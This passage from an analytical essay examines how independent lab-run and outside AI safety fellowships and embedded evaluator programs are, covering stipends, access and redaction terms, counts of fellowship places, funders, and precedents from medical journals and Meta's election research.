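These sums are enough for many projects. If each of Mara's 200 trials cost $20 (an invented price), the full test would cost $4,000, and she could run it 15 times on her $60,000 budget. But that budget would not cover an investigation as large as the one into the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits, nearly seven times an Anthropic fellow's budget. OpenAI provided the credits free.

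Credits from a lab make experiments on its own models cheap, but a fellow who wants to test a competitor's model or rent machines for an open-weight one may need other money. If credits make up most of the budget, they can influence the choice of research question even when the mentor leaves it open. An applicant can ask how much of the compute budget can be spent elsewhere.

### The cost of waiting for open models

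A researcher who needs access to a closed model's internals and has no arrangement with a lab must wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which is also the length of an Anthropic fellowship.

Suppose a company releases a closed model on January 1, and an open model matches it on May 1. An outsider who then spends four months studying the open model's internals finishes on September 1. Someone with full access to the closed model could have finished on May 1. If the company also used its model internally for two months before release, the outsider's result comes ten months after the company began using the model. When companies release several new models a year, this may be too late to affect any decision about the closed model.

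The delay does much less harm to basic research. If a project traces how models in general turn a question into an answer, the result may be just as useful in September. The fellows' open-source tool for tracing a model's steps is an example. The four months matter most when someone has to decide whether to release a particular model, or whether staff should stop using it.

Waiting doesn't solve every problem either. Two models can get the same scores on standard tests and have different flaws, because their developers trained them differently. A study of an open model can suggest that Claude might have a weakness, but only a test of Claude can confirm it. The gap may also be longer than four months for the ability a study needs.

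Anthropic's fellows face the same delay whenever they need a model's internals and turn to open models. But their mentors know what has gone wrong in newer models and may be able to suggest questions that will still matter when the paper comes out. A university group could get similar advice from a monthly call with a lab researcher, without anyone joining a fellowship.

### Outsiders inside the labs

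The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much outsiders can learn in a short time, and on what terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, of two days. It invited them back after they raised questions about how it had compiled their data, then again after they reported that the data were incomplete. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment apart from the credits.

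OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13 and excluded earlier incidents in training, its own response and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could redact anything not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and the company allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Because there was so much material, they left much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable.

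The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But an organization that wants to be invited back faces pressure like Mara's when she hopes for a job, and refusing a fee does not remove it.

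Access hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) used non-public material to review a section of Anthropic's risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and the wording of a survey on how staff used the company's models. Earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. So outsiders were studying unreleased models before OpenAI announced a fellowship that doesn't give access to them.

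Researchers can also get access to lab models by working at a government institute. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Britain's institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch that June. An institute pays its staff from public funds, so their salaries do not depend on pleasing a lab. But the American agreements were voluntary memorandums of understanding, and a new government can change an institute's priorities.

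### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. Two months later, the companies differed widely in how far they had carried out these promises.

Anthropic was the first to open its systems, to METR, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the work had begun. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.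 The table compares the terms that bear most on independence.

| Outsiders | Access | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | redactions, but no veto over findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | approval before publication |
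| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | a handful of models, raw reasoning and selected tests | approval of assessors and access requests; no publication about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | a scope narrower than METR had proposed |

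Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge, but redactions limited the first result. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Reuters had described Anthropic's right to redact as covering "narrowly defined redactions", whereas METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment about it.

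Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights. Reuters reported that the company was developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those in the two higher tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Another evaluator, Accenture, is a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Yet Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture does not seem to meet that standard, and a fellow living on an Anthropic stipend would not meet it either.

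OpenAI has so far given assessors less access than Altman promised. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

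Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over so much of it. The headline goes too far, because an outsider with the rights that Apollo and Transluce have can at least show readers where the company stopped the inquiry. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will publish a list of the access it requested but did not get.

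Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He pointed out that OpenAI presented the program as part of its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some of what it learns.

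OpenAI called these assessments a first phase, so it may still fulfill the pledge. Transluce was due to start only in early December and expects a second assessment with broader access in 2027. The pilot will look like a cautious start if OpenAI grants more of Transluce's requests then, but if the same limits remain, Altman will have promised more than the company was willing to give.

### Who can take access away

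In all of these arrangements, the company can decline to renew access, and it can often narrow that access sooner by refusing a request. It also employs the people outsiders deal with. When OpenAI fired Korbak, the Hugging Face investigators lost a contact they had no power to protect.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter suggested that the law should require this access for serious incidents if companies refused to grant it. A lawsuit can also make companies hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state's lawyers may be able to demand records that no invited assessor could see, though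 much of what they obtain could stay confidential.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once a researcher has downloaded it. A university group can study it for years, publish without asking the developer, and let others repeat the work on the same model. If a delay of a few months is acceptable for the research, these are considerable advantages over a position inside a lab.

Researchers who need internal access can bargain better if they have other sources of income and a reputation that the company would like to be associated with. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it could turn down a lab's money and still send people to investigate. A fellow on a four-month stipend can't bargain in the same way, and would gain more independence from a job at an organization like METR than from access to the lab's systems.

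## How much of the route into the field runs through the labs

Organizations like METR need trained people, and fellowships do much of the training. If labs ran most of the fellowships, METR would have to recruit its assessors from people who had learned the work at the companies they would assess. Nobody publishes the labs' share of entry places, but the public figures allow a rough estimate.

### A count for 2026

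Full-time, paid, fixed-term research places in AI safety that began in 2026 are the easiest to count. This excludes doctorates, ordinary jobs and SPAR, which is part-time and unpaid.

Anthropic planned to match its first fellows with mentors in March 2025 and has now had more than 200 fellows. About 15 were in the pilot and 32 in the second cohort, which leaves roughly 150 for 2026. Some of these work on capabilities or economics, so safety and security fellows could make up between half and nearly all of the 150. OpenAI's cohort may have 10 to 30 fellows, which is a guess based on the size of Anthropic's first two cohorts.

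MATS counted 446 fellows in total when it invited applications for summer 2026, and over 630 researchers by that August. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, 120 of the roughly 185 newcomers were in the summer cohort, the program's largest so far. MATS then added an autumn cohort but did not publish its size, so the year's total is probably between 240 and 300.

The other outside programs are harder to count. In an independent researcher's hand-compiled dataset, eight of them, including GovAI's fellowship and ERA in Cambridge, had 429 alumni, close to the 446 fellows MATS had trained. These eight have probably grown more slowly than MATS since then, but the dataset omits Astra and LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London. A combined total of 150 to 300 places a year seems plausible for all these programs.

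Many MATS fellows also work under lab staff. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists 13 mentors for summer 2026, 11 from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Arthur Conmy had separate streams that summer, so at least 15 of the 100 mentors worked at labs. The share of fellows with a lab mentor may be higher, because some mentors take several fellows. Nanda planned to take about eight for an earlier cohort, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*. If he took eight in summer 2026 and the other 14 lab mentors took two each, lab staff supervised 36 of the 120 fellows, or 30 percent.

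| Places beginning in 2026 | Low lab share | Middle | High lab share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety and security | 75 | 115 | 150 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| MATS | 300 | 270 | 240 |
| Other outside programs | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| **Lab-run share of all places** | **12%** | **22%** | **32%** |
| MATS places with a lab mentor | 45 (15%) | 81 (30%) | 96 (40%) |
| **Share that is lab-run or has a lab mentor** | **19%** | **36%** | **48%** |

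In the middle case, labs run 135 of the 605 places, and their staff supervise another 81 at MATS. So labs probably run about a fifth of the places and have a direct part in about a third. The low and high columns combine several unlikely values, but even in the high column, about half of the places have no lab sponsor or known lab mentor.

The lab-run share depends on what counts as a place. Adding the 137 projects from a single round of SPAR, with one person on each, would lower the share in the middle case from 22 to 18 percent. The 605 places also represent fewer than 605 people, because some people do one fellowship after another. In the hand-compiled dataset, 21.5 percent of alumni had done at least one other fellowship.

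Four figures would narrow the range considerably: the number of Anthropic fellows in each workstream, the size of OpenAI's cohort, the size of each smaller outside program, and the number of fellows per mentor at MATS. The organizations already have these figures and could publish them without revealing anything about individual fellows. An estimate of everyone who enters the field would also have to include doctoral students and people labs hire directly, and nobody seems to have counted either group.

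### The same pitches and the same building

A fellow with a lab mentor at MATS has a different sponsor from an Anthropic fellow but may choose from a similar list of projects. MATS's *Anthropic* describes a stream led by 11 of the company's researchers, in which Anthropic runs a pitch session at the start of the program. Fellows may also pitch ideas. They have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences, and whoever pitched a fellow's project becomes the primary mentor.

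In the earlier joint stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations pitched ideas at that session. MATS's *Autumn 2026* no longer mentions pitches from other organizations in this stream. If that description is complete, the stream's autumn fellows had ideas from fewer employers to choose from than its summer fellows did. MATS fellows who want a different choice can apply to other streams in the same cohort. One biosecurity mentor, for example, gives fellows a lot of freedom to define their own project.

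MATS still gives these fellows a stipend and a research manager that are independent of the mentor's company, which a lab-run program cannot do. If Mara fell out with an Anthropic mentor at MATS, she could complain to someone Anthropic doesn't pay, but she would still need the mentor's reference. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 21 respondents named a mentor's reference among the ways the program had helped them, 24 named professional connections and 30 named a stronger résumé. The most common answer was research or technical skill, with 32.

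Besides supporting Astra and the two labs' fellowships, Constellation places people in jobs, helps founders start organizations and brings researchers together with senior decision-makers. Its Berkeley center receives more than 300 visitors a week. Someone who does well there can meet a mentor, a future employer and a future co-founder at lunch, whichever program brought them in.

This concentration has advantages. A fellow whose lab mentor leaves can turn to somebody at Redwood down the corridor, and an OpenAI fellow hears from people who think OpenAI is reckless. Sharing staff also saves each program the cost of its own office and support team. But a newcomer who makes a bad impression in the building may make it on several employers at once.

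Constellation also favors applicants who already know someone there. Its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* asks for at least two references and encourages applicants to include one from the Constellation network when possible. An able physicist in Ohio may not know anyone in that network, while a former MATS fellow probably does. The preference saves the selectors time, since they can more easily judge a reference from someone they know, but it also makes each round of fellows somewhat more like the last.

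Three of the 11 empirical mentors on Constellation's list for Astra (27 percent) are lab researchers. They take part through their companies' own fellowships, so counting them again as Astra mentors would exaggerate the labs' role in Astra. None of the 34 strategy and governance mentors worked at a frontier developer. Thirteen of them worked at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, so Astra's mentors include more people from funders than from labs.

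### Who pays for the outside programs

Neither MATS nor Constellation names its main donors in the descriptions it gives applicants. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host disclosed that he had supported MATS as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has also made grants to MATS. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

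Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Either may have sold or given away shares since then, so their current holdings would need checking. The public evidence about Constellation's funding is weaker. Its interim chief executive used to work at Coefficient Giving, and many of Astra's mentors work there now, but these staff links don't show who Constellation's donors are.

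An investment in Anthropic doesn't give the company control over a program the investor funds. Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he probably wouldn't have done if he cared only about his shares. A more likely problem is that funding for outside programs could rise and fall with the value of the labs. If lab shares make up 60 percent of a donor's wealth and lose half their value, the donor is 30 percent poorer. A scandal that lowered the value of lab shares could therefore reduce funding for outside scrutiny while making that scrutiny more urgent.

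Labs also pay directly for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with more than $10 million, is funded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by philanthropic donors including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Meridian Institute administered the fund at first. After Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the forum, which the four companies founded, took over management. This removed an intermediary between the companies and the researchers they fund.

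OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute created and that supports research worldwide. If a company has no say in choosing the grants, contributing to a government body's fund gives it less influence over a particular researcher than supplying that researcher's mentor, stipend and project would.

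Small outside organizations can also depend on a lab as a customer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that assessors may rely too heavily on regular contracts from one AI company, or hold shares in it because they used to work there. The same concern would apply to Constellation if Anthropic and OpenAI pay it to support their fellowships. There is no public information on whether they do, or on how much of its budget the payments cover. Constellation would find it hard to risk offending either company if the payments made up half its budget, though they would matter little at ten percent.

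### Where the alumni go

The outside programs report that most of their alumni stay in the field. MATS reports a figure of 75 percent for those who took part before 2026, down from 80 percent for those who graduated before 2025. The drop may only mean that the newest graduates are still looking for work. Constellation reports that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort have full-time AI safety jobs.

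These figures do not give the number of alumni who went to labs. MATS reported more than 200 alumni at "Anthropic, GoogleDeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more", and Astra's list of destinations also mixes labs with independent bodies. What MATS has published is consistent with 150 of the 200 having joined labs, which would make it largely a recruitment channel for the companies, or with 50, which would make it mainly a source of people to check them.

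The hand-compiled dataset comes closer to an answer. It covers the profiles of 647 alumni and current participants from nine outside fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. Its author used AI tools to extract career details, then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. He estimated that 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

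That number excludes everyone on a lab's safety team, where most alumni who join a lab would presumably want to work, so it is not the share who went to labs. The author warned that he had produced the estimate quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and that it gives only a general indication. The dataset includes no lab-run fellowships and covers 218 MATS alumni, about half of those MATS had by then. If the missing half are harder to find online because they have left the field, the results will look too favorable.

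Even so, 4.5 percent is useful evidence against the fear that outside programs mostly train people who then build more capable models. If the true figure were three times as high, more than 85 percent of alumni would still be doing something else. The number of alumni who joined labs' safety teams matters more. It is unknown, but someone with access to the dataset could probably find it in a few weeks.

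### Higher pay and a larger pool

Critics of lab-run fellowships worry that they draw people away from the outside programs by paying more. The difference in stipends is large.

| Program | Stipend per week | Main extras for living costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | $3,850, or £2,310 in Britain | none stated |
| OpenAI | $3,850 | none stated |
| Astra | about $1,940 | shared meals |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $1,250 | housing, meals, travel |
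| MATS, winter 2027 | $1,600 | housing, meals, travel |
| LASR Labs | about £1,150 | food, travel support |

Larkin lists $1,250 a week for MATS's winter 2027 cohort, but MATS offers that cohort $6,400 a month, which comes to $19,200 over 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week. If we assume that housing and meals in Berkeley are worth $700 a week, MATS in effect pays about $2,300 a week, and Anthropic pays two-thirds more. The gap is wider at Astra and LASR Labs, whose stipends are half of Anthropic's American and British rates. An Astra fellow may work in the same room as an Anthropic fellow doing similar research.

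Some applicants with offers from both a lab and an outside program will presumably choose the lab for the money. MATS raised its stipend by 28 percent between the autumn and winter cohorts, possibly in response to the competition, although it gave no reason in its announcements. But the outside programs are not short of applicants. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. If 30 of the best applicants had gone to Anthropic instead, MATS could have offered their places to the next 30. Its fellows might have been slightly weaker on average, but it would have trained just as many people, in addition to the 30 at Anthropic.

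The other account is that lab-run fellowships enlarge the field and that some of the people they train later work for independent bodies. Higher pay helps them bring in more people. Anthropic's stipend is equivalent to $200,000 a year, while MATS pays the equivalent of about $83,000 plus free housing. An engineer with children and a mortgage may be able to leave a job for Anthropic's stipend but not for MATS's, and free housing in Berkeley is worth little to someone whose family lives in another city.

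The best evidence that fellowships can produce independent organizations comes from MATS. MATS says that around 10 percent of its alumni have helped found safety organizations or research teams, more than 30 in all. One respondent to its alumni survey wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and another thought MATS had brought forward Timaeus's research agenda by more than a year. MATS chose which answers to publish, and founders may be generous to a program they liked. Still, OpenAI now accepts Apollo's staff as assessors.

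This shows what an outside program can achieve with some lab mentors. It is much weaker evidence about fellowships that labs run themselves. Anthropic doesn't name the other organizations where its fellows found safety work, or say how many fellows they hired. A list of destinations that separates labs from independent organizations would be more informative than another percentage of people working in AI safety.

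### What the fellows would have done otherwise

Both accounts depend on what the fellows would have done if the lab had offered no places. Suppose Mara turns down MATS to go to Anthropic. Anthropic has then changed where she trains, and MATS can give her place to somebody else. If she would otherwise have stayed in physics, Anthropic has brought a new person into the field. These two cases look the same in a count of fellows.

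An example with invented figures shows how much the answer matters. Suppose that 35 of 100 lab fellows end up doing safety work outside the labs, while the rest join a lab or leave the field. Suppose also that 60 of every 100 people who train in an outside program end up doing such work. The table shows how many people would be doing safety work outside the labs in each case.

| Lab fellows who would otherwise have trained in an outside program | No lab fellowship | Lab fellowship, vacated outside places stay empty | Lab fellowship, newcomers fill the vacated places |
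|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 18 | 35 | 53 |
| 58 of 100 | about 35 | 35 | about 70 |
| 80 of 100 | 48 | 35 | 83 |

If the vacated places stay empty, the lab's program reduces the number of independent researchers when more than about 58 of its 100 fellows would have trained elsewhere. If newcomers fill those places, the program adds 35 independent researchers in every row. With 2,200 people applying for 120 places, newcomers should be easy to find, so I think crowding out among fellows is probably a smaller danger than the difference in pay suggests.

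Mentors are harder to replace. A senior researcher with time for two fellows can supervise them in the company's program or at MATS, but usually not in both. If labs moved mentors from outside programs to their own, the places those mentors supervised would disappear from the outside programs. Anthropic hasn't done this on a large scale, since 11 of its researchers were still listed as MATS mentors for autumn 2026. If that number fell while Anthropic's own program kept growing, it would be an early sign of crowding out.

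The table also counts every researcher as equally useful. If the lab attracts the few people who would have founded an organization like Apollo, the outside field could lose a lot even as its numbers grow. Those people are the hardest to identify in advance, and an average over 100 fellows does not show their effect.

A lottery among similar applicants would give the clearest answer. In a forum comment, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, discussed what would happen if MATS chose a typical cohort of 100 or more at random from its applicants. A less drastic option would be to admit the strongest applicants as usual and draw lots only among those the selectors could not rank. For example, a lab could choose 32 of 64 equally promising people by lot and check two years later where all 64 were working.

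If 80 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the losers were then in AI safety, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. Detecting a difference between 80 and 65 percent would take two or three such cohorts. To measure crowding out, the lab would also have to ask which of the losers had trained in another program. At these acceptance rates, selectors already turn away many people they can barely tell apart from those they admit, though they may still dislike leaving decisions to chance.

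### The case for independent funders

*The case for independent AI safety funding*, by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, gives four reasons for supporting researchers at universities and nonprofits. Labs have a financial incentive to prefer safety measures that help their business and to play down serious risks. Outside researchers may feel freer to disagree with a lab or point out irresponsible conduct. Labs favor methods that suit their strengths, such as work on large current models, while nonprofits and universities are better placed to try new ones. Finally, outside organizations may be better at training newcomers.

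The first two reasons still hold, and lab-run fellowships arguably strengthen them, because the companies now influence people at the start of their careers as well as their own staff. The other two are weaker now. The fund, which launched in December 2023, wrote that labs did not focus on training newcomers, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since started their fellowships. Both fellowships also cover adversarial robustness, which the fund had listed among the subjects that labs neglected. Its point that labs neglect alignment theory has held up better.

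The fund has an interest in the conclusion too, because it raises money for the kind of work it recommends. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has the same interest and makes a similar case for "independent funding voices outside of major AI labs". It also says someone must be able to judge early-career researchers who work outside major institutions and support people whose path doesn't fit a standard program. A grant could let Mara spend six months on the promises project that no lab mentor would pitch, without having to persuade a fellowship to offer it.

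Independent funders have preferences too. The book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that philanthropy in this area concentrates unusually heavily on technical issues at the expense of social ones. It also describes a tension in the community between advancing AI through leading labs and making it safe. If the field depended on two or three such donors, researchers would not rely on the labs' budgets but would have to please the donors instead. Several funders with different views would protect researchers better than one large funder, because one could support a proposal that another rejected.

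An Anthropic fellowship costs roughly $127,000 for the stipend and compute. At that rate, 100 more places outside the labs would cost about $13 million a year, which is modest by the standards of AI companies. If none of the new fellows had lab mentors, the share of places with direct lab involvement would fall from 36 to 31 percent in the middle estimate. The funders would also have to find mentors, and MATS needed 100 for its 120 fellows in summer 2026.

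## How to choose or design a fellowship that protects independence

Funders of new places and applicants choosing among existing ones both have to judge a fellowship by its terms, but the most important terms are rarely advertised. An applicant can find them in seven steps. At each step, a term is strong if it limits in writing what the company can do, and weak if it leaves the decision to the company. The company gives something up by agreeing to strong terms, so applicants should expect to ask for them.

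| Step | Weak term | Strong term | What the strong term costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the agreement | it arrives after the applicant has quit a job | it is public when applications open | critics can quote it and will notice changes |
| 2. Find who selects | company staff choose, on unstated criteria | a panel with an outside majority chooses | mentors may get fellows they would not have picked |
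| 3. Find who may veto a topic | any manager can stop a project at any time | fellows may propose questions, and one named person can refuse, with written reasons | mentors spend time on projects the company cannot use |
| 4. Read the review clause | the fellow needs consent to publish, with no deadline for an answer | the company has 30 days to request cuts, only for security or confidentiality | it cannot stop an embarrassing paper |
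| 5. Check who owns code and data | the company owns everything, and the fellow's access ends with the term | the fellow owns the work and the company gets a license | competitors may use the code |
| 6. Ask what happens to a negative result | the company decides whether anyone hears of it | the company lists every project and its outcome | outsiders see its failures and dead ends |
| 7. Ask what funding follows if no job does | the stipend stops on the last day | an outside body pays for three more months | about $46,000 a fellow at the current stipend |

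A fellow may have to sign more than one document. Anthropic told applicants to its pilot that they would not officially be its employees, and the staffing partner that employed the next cohort would have had its own contract. A generous publication clause in one document does little to protect a fellow if another forbids her to disclose anything she learned from her mentor. She should ask to see everything she will have to sign, and ask which document prevails if two conflict.

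A company's veto over a project does more damage late in the project than at the start. If a manager can stop Mara's monitor test in week 10, the company can end the project after seeing her first results. She should therefore ask who can stop a project once it is under way, as well as who approves topics in week 1.

In the review clause, the definition of "confidential" deserves the closest reading. If it covers all of the project's results, restricting the review to confidential information doesn't narrow the review at all. The clause should also allow the fellow to publish if the deadline passes without an answer, and specify who decides disputes. Even with a 30-day limit, the review can take up a quarter of a four-month term, so Mara would have to submit her paper for review by about week 13 to publish it before her stipend stops.

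The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its research sponsors settle who owns intellectual property in advance, in the research agreement, according to MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*. If MIT's researchers alone create an invention, the sponsor can seek an exclusive, non-exclusive or internal-use license. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement*, a public template for contractors, has one clause on what each side already owned and another on what the contractor delivers. There is no public sign that fellows sign it, but a fellow who arrives with her own code should look for both kinds of clause in her agreement.

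For step 6, an applicant can ask the company to name a project with a negative result it disliked and show where the fellow published it. A negative result is a finding that a method failed or that one of the company's claims was wrong.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

In the next table, "met" means the company has publicly committed to the strong term, "unmet" means its public terms lack or contradict it, and "undisclosed" means an applicant cannot tell.

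| Strong term | Anthropic, safety fellows | OpenAI, first cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Public agreement | unmet: not in the call for applications | unmet: not in the call for applications |
| Selection by an outside panel | unmet: Constellation manages applications on Anthropic's behalf | unmet: OpenAI reviews the submissions |
| Fellows' own questions, limited veto | unmet: mentors pitch, and projects must fit company priorities | undisclosed |
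| Limited review | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Fellow owns code and data | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Every outcome made public | unmet: a publication rate, but no account of the other projects | undisclosed: fellows must produce an output, but it need not be public |
| Funding if no job follows | undisclosed: help with finding safety jobs, no mention of money | undisclosed |

Neither program's public terms meet any of the seven items. Anthropic has four items unmet and OpenAI only two, mostly because Anthropic describes its program in more detail. A company could improve its score by publishing less, so an applicant should ask about "undisclosed" items rather than count them as better than "unmet" ones. The private contracts may also protect independence better than the public terms suggest. Mara's hypothetical contract let her publish without permission, but an outsider would still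 have had to mark her fellowship "undisclosed".

Publishing the terms would not be difficult. Anthropic already posts the full official rules of another program, AI for Science, on its website. Those rules cover taxes, the company's use of what researchers type into its models, and its right to publish anonymized findings from interviews with the researchers. The fellowship's rules on review and ownership would probably be shorter.

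### What medical journals demand of sponsors

Medical researchers used to sign contracts that let a drug company keep the data to itself and stop a paper it disliked. In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals said they would not publish studies whose sponsors had sole control of the data or the power to withhold publication. They urged researchers to negotiate for a substantial say in study design, access to the raw data, responsibility for the analysis, and the right to publish. The editors could refuse such studies because companies wanted their trials published in journals that doctors read.

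The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors still revises these rules, and ICMJE (2026) now recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind a study. When university and company researchers write a paper together, at least one university author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. The research agreement should state what access sponsored researchers have, and an editor may ask which authors used that access. According to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, the committee also advises authors to avoid agreements that restrict their access to data, whether or not the sponsor is commercial. A foundation that funds outside fellowships would have to follow the same rule as a lab.

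Some companies have endorsed similar principles. Grant reported in *Overhauling Industry-Sponsored Studies* that eight major drug companies and a group of journal editors had agreed on ten recommendations, including giving authors full access to trial data and publishing all findings, even negative ones. Grant noted that the benefits depended on whether anyone carried out the recommendations.

ICMJE has no authority to enforce its rules at non-member journals, and no editor can demand a trial that a company chose not to run. The rules therefore protect researchers' independence in reporting findings much better than their independence in choosing questions. In the 2017 Cochrane review, sponsored studies still reported more favorable results than others, although some of the reviewed studies may predate the rules.

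AI safety has no equally powerful gatekeeper. A lab can put a fellow's paper on its own website and reach most of the people who matter within a day, so if a conference refused papers written under weak contracts, the lab would lose some prestige but few readers. Conferences could still ask authors whether anyone else could have stopped the paper, and which authors saw the raw data. In Mara's case, the data would be the records of her 200 trials, and readers should know if only her mentor could open them.

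### The Meta election studies

Technology research has its own precedent in studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both, worked with outside academics on 17 planned papers. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he watched more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews with the research team, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews.

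The academics had better terms than either AI fellowship advertises. They controlled the study design, the interpretation of results and the framing of the papers, and every lead author came from outside Meta. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They preregistered their studies, recording their plans before seeing the results. Meta's executives were not supposed to learn the results until a few weeks before publication. When Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the first papers came out, the academic team's leaders objected and the company waited.

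Meta mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he argued that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission".

The academics first needed Meta's permission when choosing experiments. They could have people leave Facebook for a while, or show them posts chronologically instead of in the order chosen by an algorithm. Some also wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced political hostility, but Meta refused. The company could also block work that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal agreement. These are good reasons for a veto, but the academics never had the raw data they needed to check Meta's judgment. They could inspect the code and watch Meta's researchers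 run it on a shared screen.

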